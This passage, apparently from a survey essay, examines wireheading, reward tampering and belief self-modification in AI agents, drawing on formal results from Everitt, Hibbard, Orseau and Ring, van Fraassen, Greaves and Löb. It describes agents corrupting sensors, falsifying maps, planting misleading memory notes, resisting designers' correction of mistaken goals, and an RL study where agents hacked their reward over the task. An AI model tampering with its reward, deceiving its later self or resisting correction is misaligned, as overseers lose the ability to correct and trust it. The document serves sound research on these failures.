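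An agent that gets its reward from the delusion box may even need to know the truth. In Ring and Orseau's second model, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker can collect a reward of 1 at every step while its code stays intact, but loses this reward if something replaces the code with a simpler program. In the special case they analysed, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, so it has to know about anything that threatens the code. The prediction-seeker faces what they call a cruel dilemma, because watching for danger exposes it to observations that it may fail to predict.

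But the need to survive does not always make an agent curious. Ring and Orseau also describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. An agent that aims to preserve its code will eventually stop taking that action permanently, so it will never find out if the danger later disappears.

Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on reward tampering that an agent has some reason to leave its reward program's camera alone if it also uses that camera to find its way around. A designer who gives the reward program a separate camera removes this reason.

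### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, arrived at his remedy for the covered lens by examining his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight and he could not hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs, and he judged their happiness from his mental model of the house, not from what he was seeing. He proposed that an artificial agent should likewise learn a model of its environment and compute its utility from the model:

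u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · u_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* is the model it has learned, and *z* is a possible history of the world's hidden states. The sum runs over every possible *z*, and the agent weights the score of each one by its probability under *q*.

Hibbard tested the idea on two toy problems. In one, three on-off variables follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of deviation at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both observations, but Hibbard proved that it leaves them alone, because overwriting them would make it lose track of the pattern and guess less accurately. In the other problem, the agent predicts a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. With unaltered observations, it is right on three steps out of four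 and on half of the rest, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, its average falls to 0.5.

These agents protect their senses because they need observations. Hibbard acknowledged that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the right model would no longer need observations and would have no reason to protect them. The designers also have to describe in advance what the agent should care about, such as the health of a particular person, and hope that the description will match something in the model it learns. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) granted that his remedy requires an accurate model, but replied that agents with inaccurate models will run into much simpler trouble, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

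The remedy still leaves the agent's model, like the robot's map, open to tampering. Hibbard proved that an agent will not rewrite its utility function if it adopts only changes that it currently rates as strict improvements. He noticed that this seemed to forbid improving the model as well, and answered that an agent learns its model from past observations rather than choosing it for its consequences. In his framework, the agent therefore never considers switching to a more pleasant model. That is a sensible design, but an agent with write access to its model could still make that switch, and Hibbard's proof does not cover this case.

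### Three ways to value a change to oneself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change themselves at will. At every step, the agent acts on the world and chooses either the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function it will have from the next step on. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface. It can replace its utility function with one that assigns the maximum value of 1 to everything by submitting a certain command instead of a move.

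Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it estimates the value of doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguished three value functions. They differ in which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future and in whether the agent considers that it will act differently once changed.

Suppose the agent plays one game per step, wins 60% of the time, and values each game at 0.9 times the one before. Without the edit, its expected discounted total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 wins. After the edit, it would be content with any result and would win only 5% of its games.

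| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy that the agent expects to act on | Value of no edit | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because the new utility function will give every future game a perfect score, which makes the edit worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. The ignorant agent overlooks the edit's effect on its play, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent would play the current game as well as ever, but it foresees that it would lose most of the others. It therefore values the edit at only 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 and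 declines.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function in the situations it reaches. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

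"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected score in the short run, and then keep its mistaken beliefs about the world. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since this changes the agent's observations rather than the agent itself.

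### The assumption about beliefs

The proof relies on an assumption that matters a great deal for belief edits:

ρ(*e* | *h*) = ρ(*e* | *ȟ*)

In this formula, ρ is the agent's probability for its next observation *e*, *h* is the full history up to and including its latest action, and *ȟ* is the same history without any record of self-modification. Under this assumption, the agent expects the same observations whether or not it has modified itself. The model also has only one ρ, which no modification can replace. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that its modifications cannot affect what it observes.

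In the proof, the agent uses the same probabilities and utility function to evaluate its original policy and a possible new one, so a worse policy cannot score higher. If a modification could change the probabilities, the comparison would no longer be fair.

This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because a policy can be any rule that turns histories into actions, so many belief edits amount to policy changes. An agent that raises its credence in the bridge to 0.99 has in effect adopted a policy of crossing. A realistic agent judges that policy by its present credence and rejects it. Ring and Orseau's second model explicitly allows belief edits, since the code that the agent can rewrite contains its ρ. The agent judges each possible successor by its current ρ.

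The theorem assumes that the next observation does not depend on the belief edit, so it does not cover some edits. The assumption fails when a walker crosses more steadily because she is confident, or when a buyer pays more because he can read the seller's mind.

The theorem also omits a fourth kind of agent, which judges the future by the *probabilities* it will have then, just as a hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. The agent at the bridge was of this kind, and it chose the edit even though its utility function stayed the same and it correctly foresaw what it would do. Designers could create something close to it by accident if they let a system's score depend on its own later opinion of how well it has done, as in the self-grading language models of *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* For belief edits, the theorem's conclusion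 therefore also requires the agent to judge changes to itself by its current beliefs as well as its current utility function.

### Models in which beliefs are a target

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses causal diagrams to identify six ways an agent's actions could raise its reward while bypassing the task. Two of them work by changing the agent's beliefs. A cleaning robot might overwrite a stored belief, as with the falsified map, or it might replace the routine that updates its beliefs, so that it treats every later observation as evidence of a clean floor. The second edit would last longer, because the robot would no longer conclude from seeing crumbs that the floor was dirty.

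Majha and colleagues asked whether an agent that revised its beliefs strictly by the rules of probability would be safe, but did not answer the question. Those rules alone cannot be enough, because they govern how an agent should respond to an observation, and writing to a memory address is not an observation. Safety depends on how the agent evaluates the prospect of writing to that address.

Majha and colleagues also ran simulations in which stepping on a blue tile triggered some form of tampering. In one version, the tile raised the reward to about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went for the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes failed to spot the opportunity. The simulations covered the four routes through rewards and observations, but not the two routes through beliefs.

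Everitt and colleagues published a fuller formal treatment in the same year. They analysed agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, but which can also alter their predictive model, the part that turns observations into beliefs. In their solution, the agent scores each possible future using the beliefs that its *present* model would form about it. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner could falsify its map. Its present model predicts that doing so would leave the kitchen dirty and the map wrongly marking it as clean. The robot therefore scores that future as one with a dirty kitchen, and gains nothing by falsifying the map.

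This still allows two designs. In the first, the agent expects its later actions to depend on its later model, so it has a reason to protect its present model. It might also resist further training that would improve the model. In the second, the agent plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions. It has no reason to edit or protect that model, and like the ignorant chess player, it might damage it by accident.

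Both designs depend on a reward program that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Two models might store the same belief differently, so that (0.9, 0.1) in one means what (0.1, 0.9) means in the other. If the program misreads some belief states, the agent may gain reward by entering those states. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This again excludes the cases of the nervous walker and the mind-reading buyer.

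### Testing a plan for tampering

Another approach is to have the agent check its plans before it acts. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that does not know what its principal (the person it works for) values and must learn this from the rewards it receives. The paper compares ordinary reward-seekers to people who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its users useless to the real world. An agent that cared about the actual state of the world would not enter the machine.

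Everitt and Hutter's agent keeps two sets of probabilities. One covers the reward it will actually observe in a given state of the world, and the other covers the reward that the state deserves, given what the agent knows about its principal's values. The two should agree unless something has interfered with the reward. Suppose that the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1 and that the agent has no information about which chess positions are good. It assigns every position a one-third chance of deserving a 1. If it plans to jam its sensor so that the reading is always 1, it is nearly certain to observe a 1. Because the two probabilities differ, the agent may not choose the plan. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent restricted in this way tries to improve the state of the world rather than the evidence about it.

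The test is based on a more general principle that an agent should not expect an investigation to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in a fridge should not make you more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

In the bridge example, the principle distinguishes editing from inspecting. An inspection will move the agent's credence to 1 or 0, but the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the agent's starting credence. The edit would move the credence from 0.3 to 0.99 for certain. But the principle would not rule out every bad edit. If the agent set its credence to 1 with 30% probability and to 0 with 70% probability, without looking at the bridge, the average would still be 0.3.

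Neither Everitt and Hutter's paper nor its companion, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, covers agents that edit their own beliefs. The first deals with agents that corrupt their evidence and refers readers to the second for agents that modify themselves, but the second assumes that these modifications leave beliefs unchanged.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Most of these results concern agents that always pick the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the 2016 theorem when an agent falls slightly short. They considered an agent whose choices may cost it up to a small amount ε of expected utility, counted from the start and with later utility discounted by a factor γ per step. If it can modify itself, the value that it stands to lose from step *t* onwards can be as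 large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9, the highest value the agent can expect at any step is 10. Let ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. The possible loss grows to about 0.29 by step 11 and 2.4 by step 31, and by step 45 it reaches the full 10. This happens because the agent gives the distant future so little weight that total ruin from step 45 onwards lowers the value it calculates at the start by less than 0.1. A modification that leads to ruin can therefore count as a small mistake.

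This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every such agent would deteriorate. They also found that other imperfections do not compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate belief, utility function or discount factor may lose value, but the limit on its loss stays the same over time. For example, if its probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the limit in the case above is about 1.65 out of 10, however long it has been running.

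This offers only limited reassurance about false beliefs, because Tětek and colleagues also assume that modifications do not affect beliefs. Under that assumption, the error they study stays within a fixed bound. An agent that could edit its beliefs would use the edited ones to judge the next edit, and it is an open question whether a small error would then lead to a larger one.

A proof that tampering is suboptimal does not guarantee that an agent trained by trial and error will avoid it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward modelled on satiation. The agents could relieve their own needs directly. The total reward they could gain this way had a provable cap, and solving the task was the better strategy at every setting the researchers checked. Yet in both tasks tested, the agents relieved their needs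 and left the task unsolved. They did worse with this signal than with none. When the researchers added a modest penalty for resetting the signal, the agents returned to the task.

### Memories that the agent cannot check

An agent that has edited itself may later want to know whether it did. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied agents whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can change it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their conclusion: such an agent can look for inconsistent memories, but it cannot always be certain whether something has altered its memory. Orseau and Ring also constructed an environment in which every agent that follows a fixed rule gets no reward, while one that picks its actions at random gets some on average. Hibbard thought a more realistic agent would have a small secure memory,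 which the environment can neither read nor change, alongside a larger vulnerable one. A secure log of its own edits would make it much harder for such an agent to fool its later self.

Nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of an ideal agent that is wholly part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions along with everything else. They showed that if an adversary picks its actions, it can fail to learn even that its reward always equals its last action. They do not know whether its own choices would ever cause this failure. They prefer reflective AIXI, a version that can treat its own decisions as part of the world it models. But it still requires unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself. Orseau and Ring went furthest, modeling the agent as just a collection of bits inside the computation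 that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

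## Whether a commitment to evidence survives self-modification

An agent that can edit one of its beliefs can usually also edit the way it forms beliefs, so an agent that starts out committed to evidence may find that it could easily delete that commitment. The commitment is reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and could remove it, would choose to keep it. The agent might keep it because it serves the agent's other goals. The agent might also judge, on the evidence, that following evidence is best.

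### Why an agent with other goals might commit itself

An agent that weighs edits to its beliefs one at a time can overlook harm that builds up across them. To choose a useful false belief, it has to predict how it will act on the belief, how other people will react, and what it will lose if acting on it goes badly. Those predictions depend on its other beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker calculated the best amount of optimism from the true probabilities, which someone who has already become optimistic no longer has. An agent that has already edited itself several times therefore has worse information when it chooses the next edit.

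The agent could keep an accurate copy of its beliefs and consult it whenever it considered an edit. But that copy would then guide some of its most important decisions, so there would be good reason to regard it as what the agent really believed, and the false entries would work more like acceptance.

False beliefs also spread through inference. Suppose the agent at the bridge edits its credence that the bridge is safe from 0.3 to 0.99, and an inspector then reports that the bridge is unsafe. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the inspector is careful, in which case she is always right, and a 10% chance that she is careless, in which case her report is no better than a coin toss.

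| After the inspector's report | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the bridge is safe | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Credence that the inspector is careful | 0.93 | 0.15 |

The edited agent reasons correctly. It was so sure the bridge was safe that carelessness is the most likely explanation for the inspector's report condemning it. But the agent will now also discount what she says about dams and tunnels, which the edit did not concern. It could restore its trust in her with a second edit, but then it would need another explanation for why a careful inspector condemned a bridge it believes is safe.

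### Notes from an agent that plants notes

An agent that edits itself also has less reason to trust its own records. Let *p* be the claim that the bridge is safe, and suppose that the agent finds a note in its memory file saying "*p* was checked". Its credence in *p* before reading the note is 0.3. If it only ever writes such notes honestly, one will appear with a chance of 0.9 if *p* is true and 0.1 if *p* is false. Its credence after reading the note should be

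(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agent planted the note regardless of the facts, perhaps to encourage itself. The chance of finding a note is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if *p* is true and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it is false. The credence becomes

(0.3 × 0.92) / (0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 0.276 / 0.472 ≈ 0.58

The note may be honest, but the agent can no longer assume that it is. The high river example shows what the agent loses as a result. A safe crossing is worth +10 and a fall −10, and the agent should cross only if its credence is above 0.5. Without a note, it stays where it is and gets nothing.

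| Chance of planting | Credence after finding a note | Average value of keeping notes, per bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |

Once the agent plants notes more than a third of the time, it does best to ignore all of them, including the honest ones.

These figures assume that the later self knows how often the earlier self planted notes. If it took every note to be honest, a planted one would raise its credence to 0.79 and the trick would work. But the later self normally has the same design and temptations as the earlier one, so it can guess the rate by considering what it would do. To prevent that guess, the agent would also have to falsify its beliefs about its own character.

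### Trusting one's later beliefs

Bas van Fraassen proposed a general principle about trust in one's later beliefs in "Belief and the Will" (1984). He called it Reflection:

P(*H* | P_later(*H*) = *r*) = *r*

Here P is a person's present credence and P_later is her credence at some later time. If she supposes that tomorrow morning she will be 80% sure of rain, then on that supposition she should now be 80% sure of it. This makes sense if she expects to learn more by then and to reason well, because her later credence will take into account what she has learned as well as everything she knows now.

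David Christensen objected in 1991 that a drug might make someone confident that he can fly. If he expects to take it, supposing that he will be sure tomorrow should not make him think now that he will be able to fly. The same applies to a belief edit. If the agent at the bridge supposes that an edit will leave its credence at 0.99, it should still put the probability at 0.3 now.

Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that someone will edit its credence in the bridge from 0.3 to 0.9 tonight. A bookmaker who knows this makes three offers:

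1. Today, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for $0.30. The agent must pay $1 on it if the bridge is safe, but the deal is off if no edit takes place.
2. Also today, the agent pays $0.20 for a ticket that returns $0.40 if the edit takes place.
3. Tomorrow, if the edit has taken place, the agent pays $0.90 for a ticket that wins $1 if the bridge is safe.

Each price is fair by the agent's credence at the time, but the agent loses money whether or not the edit takes place. If it does, the payoffs of the two tickets on the bridge cancel out, and the agent loses $0.60 on them and gains $0.20 on the other bet, for a net loss of $0.40. If no edit takes place, the agent loses $0.20.

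But the loss need not show that the agent is wrong to distrust the edit. An agent conditionalizes on a piece of evidence when its new credence in each claim equals its old credence in that claim given the evidence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that, without dubious assumptions of infallibility, a person who violates Reflection but obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes does not face a sure loss. A person who updates in any other way does. In the example, the agent stops conditionalizing when the edit moves its credence to 0.9 without evidence. An agent that had the same suspicion today but then conditionalized on its evidence could not be exploited in this way.

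Van Fraassen (1995) later observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. In reply, he generalised his account of opinion and no longer relied on Dutch books. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) takes the original principle to be about learning and other favourable changes of belief, and adds a new principle to it. On that reading, the original principle does not apply to Christensen's drug or to most belief edits.

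The principle also had a deeper motive. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that van Fraassen thought someone who states a degree of confidence makes a commitment and does not merely describe herself. He called this view voluntarism, though it differs from the view that people can believe at will. On this view, someone who says "I am 80% sure, but I would not trust my own opinion tomorrow" is a little like someone who makes a promise and adds that he will probably break it. Humans can mostly assume that nobody will rewrite their opinions overnight, but a self-modifying agent cannot. A commitment to evidence would give it some of the same assurance, so that it could store a conclusion, do other work, and later rely on the conclusion without rechecking it.

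### The price of an exception

An agent that follows evidence only for the sake of its goals seems to have a reason to stop whenever the stakes are high enough. Derek Parfit gave an example of such reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man fears that even if he does, the robber will kill the whole family to leave no witnesses. He takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer influence what he does, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

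A similar calculation applies to the planted notes. If the agent plants notes at a rate *w* below one third, keeping notes is worth 2 − 6*w* per bridge. Each planted note loses the agent 6 on average, because it sends the agent across a bridge when crossing is worth −4, whereas an honest system would have been worth 2. If planting a note brings some other benefit worth more than 6, such as a calmer night's work, the agent gains by planting it. The indirect argument for truth-tracking therefore gives the agent a reason against each exception, but a large enough benefit should outweigh that reason.

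A defender of the commitment can reply that the agent may misjudge when the stakes are high. Suppose the agent meets one real emergency, in which editing itself to hold a false belief would gain it 1,000 units of utility, and ten false alarms, in each of which the same edit would lose it 150. If it cannot tell them apart and makes the exception every time, it gains 1,000 and loses 1,500. Other people can add to the false alarms, since anyone who knows the agent makes exceptions in emergencies has a reason to fake one.

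This reply makes exceptions harder to justify but does not rule them out. If the real emergency were worth 2,000, the policy would be worthwhile again. An agent could avoid recalculating each time by making the commitment impossible to break, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. It should do so only if the mistakes it would avoid are worse than the emergencies it could no longer handle.

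Parfit's example also gives less support than it seems to for abandoning accurate beliefs. The man's irrationality protects him because threats no longer affect his actions. He doesn't need a false belief about the robber, the safe or his children. Making himself ignore threats while still seeing his situation accurately, if he could have done so, would have served him at least as well. People may need a drug to do this, but an agent that can edit its own policy may not.

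The man also judges accurately when he takes the drug, and the drug soon wears off. An agent that makes exceptions in the same way follows its evidence until the edit and arranges in advance to return to it. To do this safely, it needs something the edit cannot affect, such as a backup on a machine it cannot write to and a timer that restores the backup. Otherwise the edited agent may prefer its new beliefs and cancel the restoration, just as the agent with a credence of 0.99 in the bridge would refuse to go back to 0.3.

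### Whether following evidence recommends itself

So far, the commitment has been a means to other ends, but an agent that cared about accuracy for its own sake might have a less conditional reason to keep it. In "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971), David Lewis considered rules for forming estimates from evidence, including estimates of the rules' own accuracy. He called a rule immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Lewis thought that nobody could fully trust a rule without this property, and compared such a rule to a consumer magazine that recommends a different consumer magazine as the better buy.

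Whether a credence recommends itself depends on how we measure accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent whose credence is *x* expects a credence of *q* to incur a penalty of

*x*(1 − *x*) + (*q* − *x*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *x*, so an agent expects a lower penalty from keeping its current credence than from changing it to any other value. With a credence of 0.3, the agent at the bridge expects a penalty of 0.21 if it keeps that credence and 0.69 if it edits it to 0.99.

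Philosophers call a measure with this feature strictly proper. Some natural measures lack it, such as the plain distance from the truth. Under that measure, the agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it kept its credence of 0.3, but only 0.30 if it changed its credence to 0. It would therefore edit its credence to 0 and become certain that the bridge was unsafe. An agent that wanted to be accurate by this measure would make itself certain about most things it had been unsure of, without new evidence, and its designers might not notice the flaw until it could edit itself.

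In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the argument from single credences to learning by proving that, under suitable conditions, conditionalization is the only way of updating that maximises expected accuracy. Unlike Good's theorem, which concerned the practical value of evidence, theirs concerns how close an agent's beliefs come to the truth. Their proof belongs to a wider programme, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, that adapts the methods of decision theory to find out what rationality requires of beliefs.

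The proof is short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* starts from an agent with credences *b* that learns *E*, where *b*(*E*) is above zero, and it uses a strictly proper measure. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Let *b*(· | *E*) be the credences that the agent gets by conditionalizing. Because the measure is strictly proper, these credences expect themselves to incur a smaller penalty than any others.
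2. They give no weight to possibilities that *E* rules out, and they multiply the weight of every remaining possibility by the same number, 1/*b*(*E*).
3. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which option has the smallest average penalty. So the agent's original credences, applied only to the possibilities that *E* leaves open, also favour *b*(· | *E*).

In the example of the honest notes, the agent can compare ways of responding to its memory file before looking in it. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.084 if it plans to conditionalize, 0.099 if it plans to treat a note as conclusive and to conditionalize if there is no note, and 0.21 if it plans to keep its credence at 0.3 regardless. An agent that wants accurate beliefs and judges by its present credences will therefore choose to remain an agent that conditionalizes.

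Any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability will endorse them in this way, even if it has just edited them. Immodesty may help an agent keep good habits, but it is no evidence that the agent's present beliefs are good.

It also fits poorly with the reasons for self-doubt that planted notes and drugs provide. An agent that suspects someone has tampered with its reasoning should consider whether another way of responding to evidence would be more accurate than its own. Carr (2019) suggests that a revised accuracy-based approach can allow this kind of rational modesty.

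### The imps' bribe

Greaves herself found a problem with the idea that accuracy supports following evidence. In a 2013 paper, she described Emily, who is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child in front of her. Ten more children, the imps of the example, are in a summerhouse and can read Emily's mind. Each will come out to play with probability 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her.

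If Emily believes her eyes, *q* is 1 and each of the ten other children has a one-half chance of coming out, so her best credence about each is 0.5. Her Brier penalty is 0 for the child she sees and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can predict this with certainty. Her penalty is then 1 for the child she sees and 0 for each of the others, so one plainly false belief lowers her total from 2.5 to 1.

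With *n* children in the summerhouse, the penalty for believing honestly is *n*/4, so under this measure accepting the bribe improves accuracy whenever *n* is more than 4. The threshold depends on the measure, but for any measure of accuracy one can construct a garden in which accepting the bribe improves it.

Most people think that Emily should believe what she sees. If so, the theorem about conditionalization cannot rest on the idea that people should have whatever credences would make them most accurate. The theorem compares credences while holding the facts fixed, but in the garden her credence changes the facts. Carr argues that accuracy-based defences of conditionalization and related rules succeed only under a nonconsequentialist decision theory, which does not evaluate a credence solely by the results of having it.

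On such a view, Emily should judge each credence by how well it would fit the world as her evidence shows it to be, not by how many true beliefs it would bring about. Hieronymi similarly distinguished answering a question from deciding which answer it would be good to have. Some philosophers instead think Emily should accept the bribe, since a person who cares about accuracy should arguably want more of it overall. But this means advising her to break a rule that the theory was meant to justify.

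The two approaches lead to different designs for a self-modifying agent. An agent whose goal is to have as many accurate beliefs as possible will take the bribe if it can, suspending its commitment to evidence to do so. The same could happen outside enchanted gardens if a research institute offered an agent access to a hundred valuable databases on condition that it first install one false belief about the institute's founder. An agent designed to follow evidence regardless of the effect on its overall accuracy will refuse. But if it also has the general aim of being accurate and can rewrite its design to serve that aim, it has a reason to remove the requirement to follow evidence. A desire for true beliefs therefore does not guarantee that a commitment to evidence will last.

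### The Löbian obstacle

An agent deciding whether to keep its present way of reasoning must judge conclusions it has not yet reached. In a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent might consider building a successor, or leaving its later self in charge, where either would use the same standards of proof. To approve without checking every future action, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

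A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle. It applies to any consistent formal system strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this system can prove *A*, then *A* is true", it can already prove *A*. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *A* be "the bridge is safe", and write □*X* for "the system can prove *X*".

1. Construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if □*L*, then *A*".
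2. The system can prove that □*L* implies □*A*. Given a proof of *L*, it could also prove □*L*, and the two together yield *A*.
3. Suppose the system trusts its own proofs about the bridge, so that it can prove that □*A* implies *A*. By step 2, it can then prove that □*L* implies *A*.
4. This is exactly what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*, and it can therefore also prove □*L*.
5. From □*L* and step 3, it follows that *A*.

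The system has now proved that the bridge is safe without any information about it. An agent that trusted all its proofs could prove any statement, true or false. An agent can consistently trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so the standards of proof would decline with each generation. Even an agent that only wanted to stay as it was would have trouble justifying that decision.

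The obstacle applies to reasoning with certainty, but most agents work with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. An agent that has to think to find out what it will conclude tomorrow does not meet that assumption.

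Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade on claims, including mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted. The prices need not be perfectly consistent at any moment, but no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities this way gradually learns to trust its own future probabilities, roughly as van Fraassen's principle requires.

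This is only a partial answer, because the guarantee applies only in the long run and only to a future self that continues to run the same process. Early prices can be almost anything. A logical inductor also has no more reason than anyone else to trust the beliefs it will have after someone edits its prices.

### Committing not to act on what one will learn

A rational agent may also want to commit itself not to act on evidence. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a being that can perfectly predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails.

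Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that can modify itself before the toss should therefore make itself pay. But if it has made no such change and then learns that the coin landed tails, it can only lose by paying. It knows by then that it will not get the prize, so an agent that picks the best act in light of everything it has learned will refuse.

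The modification changes the agent's policy and leaves its beliefs accurate. When the agent pays after tails, it is certain that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. A false belief that the coin landed heads would not help it, and would probably make it refuse, since nobody asks for money after heads. The agent keeps its commitment to let evidence set its beliefs, but it no longer chooses each act by its value given the latest evidence.

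A policy can thus achieve some of what seemed to require false beliefs or irrationality. Someone who wants to deter an attack can commit to retaliating without believing that retaliation will do any good, and Parfit's man could commit to ignoring threats. This works only if the other party responds to the agent's policy. The children in the summerhouse respond to Emily's credence itself, so no policy that leaves her credence accurate can get her the bribe.

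Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, builds such commitments into every choice. Roughly, the agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. This might seem to make evidence irrelevant to action, but usually it does not. Demski and colleagues describe a version of the mugging with a $10 payment and a $100 prize, in which the coin may be biased and you first see some practice tosses. Suppose that *h* is your estimate of the chance that you will be the one who has to pay. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should agree to pay when

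(1 − *h*) × $100 > *h* × $10

which means that *h* must be below 10/11. Your evidence about the coin matters as much as it normally would. But if the predictor bases the prize on how likely you were to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever the tosses suggest about the bias, because each possible bias was equally likely at the start.

The rule is riskier for an agent whose starting beliefs are poor. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor has had almost no time to think when it first judges which commitments are worthwhile, so those judgements are basically arbitrary. If it binds itself to those commitments, it may later form accurate beliefs but be unable to act on them. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act on new information unless it has a good reason not to, but nobody has yet worked out how to ensure this for an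 agent that is still discovering the consequences of what it knows.

### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues also tried to prove that some agents would not modify themselves. They call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. Their simplest result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Such an agent could achieve anything self-modification would achieve by choosing a policy that behaves from the start as its modified self would. It therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

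Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot plan its response to every situation in advance. It has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot yet predict. They therefore also studied an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can get into difficulties that an agent with a single overall plan avoids. Suppose someone asks this agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that it plans both choices together.

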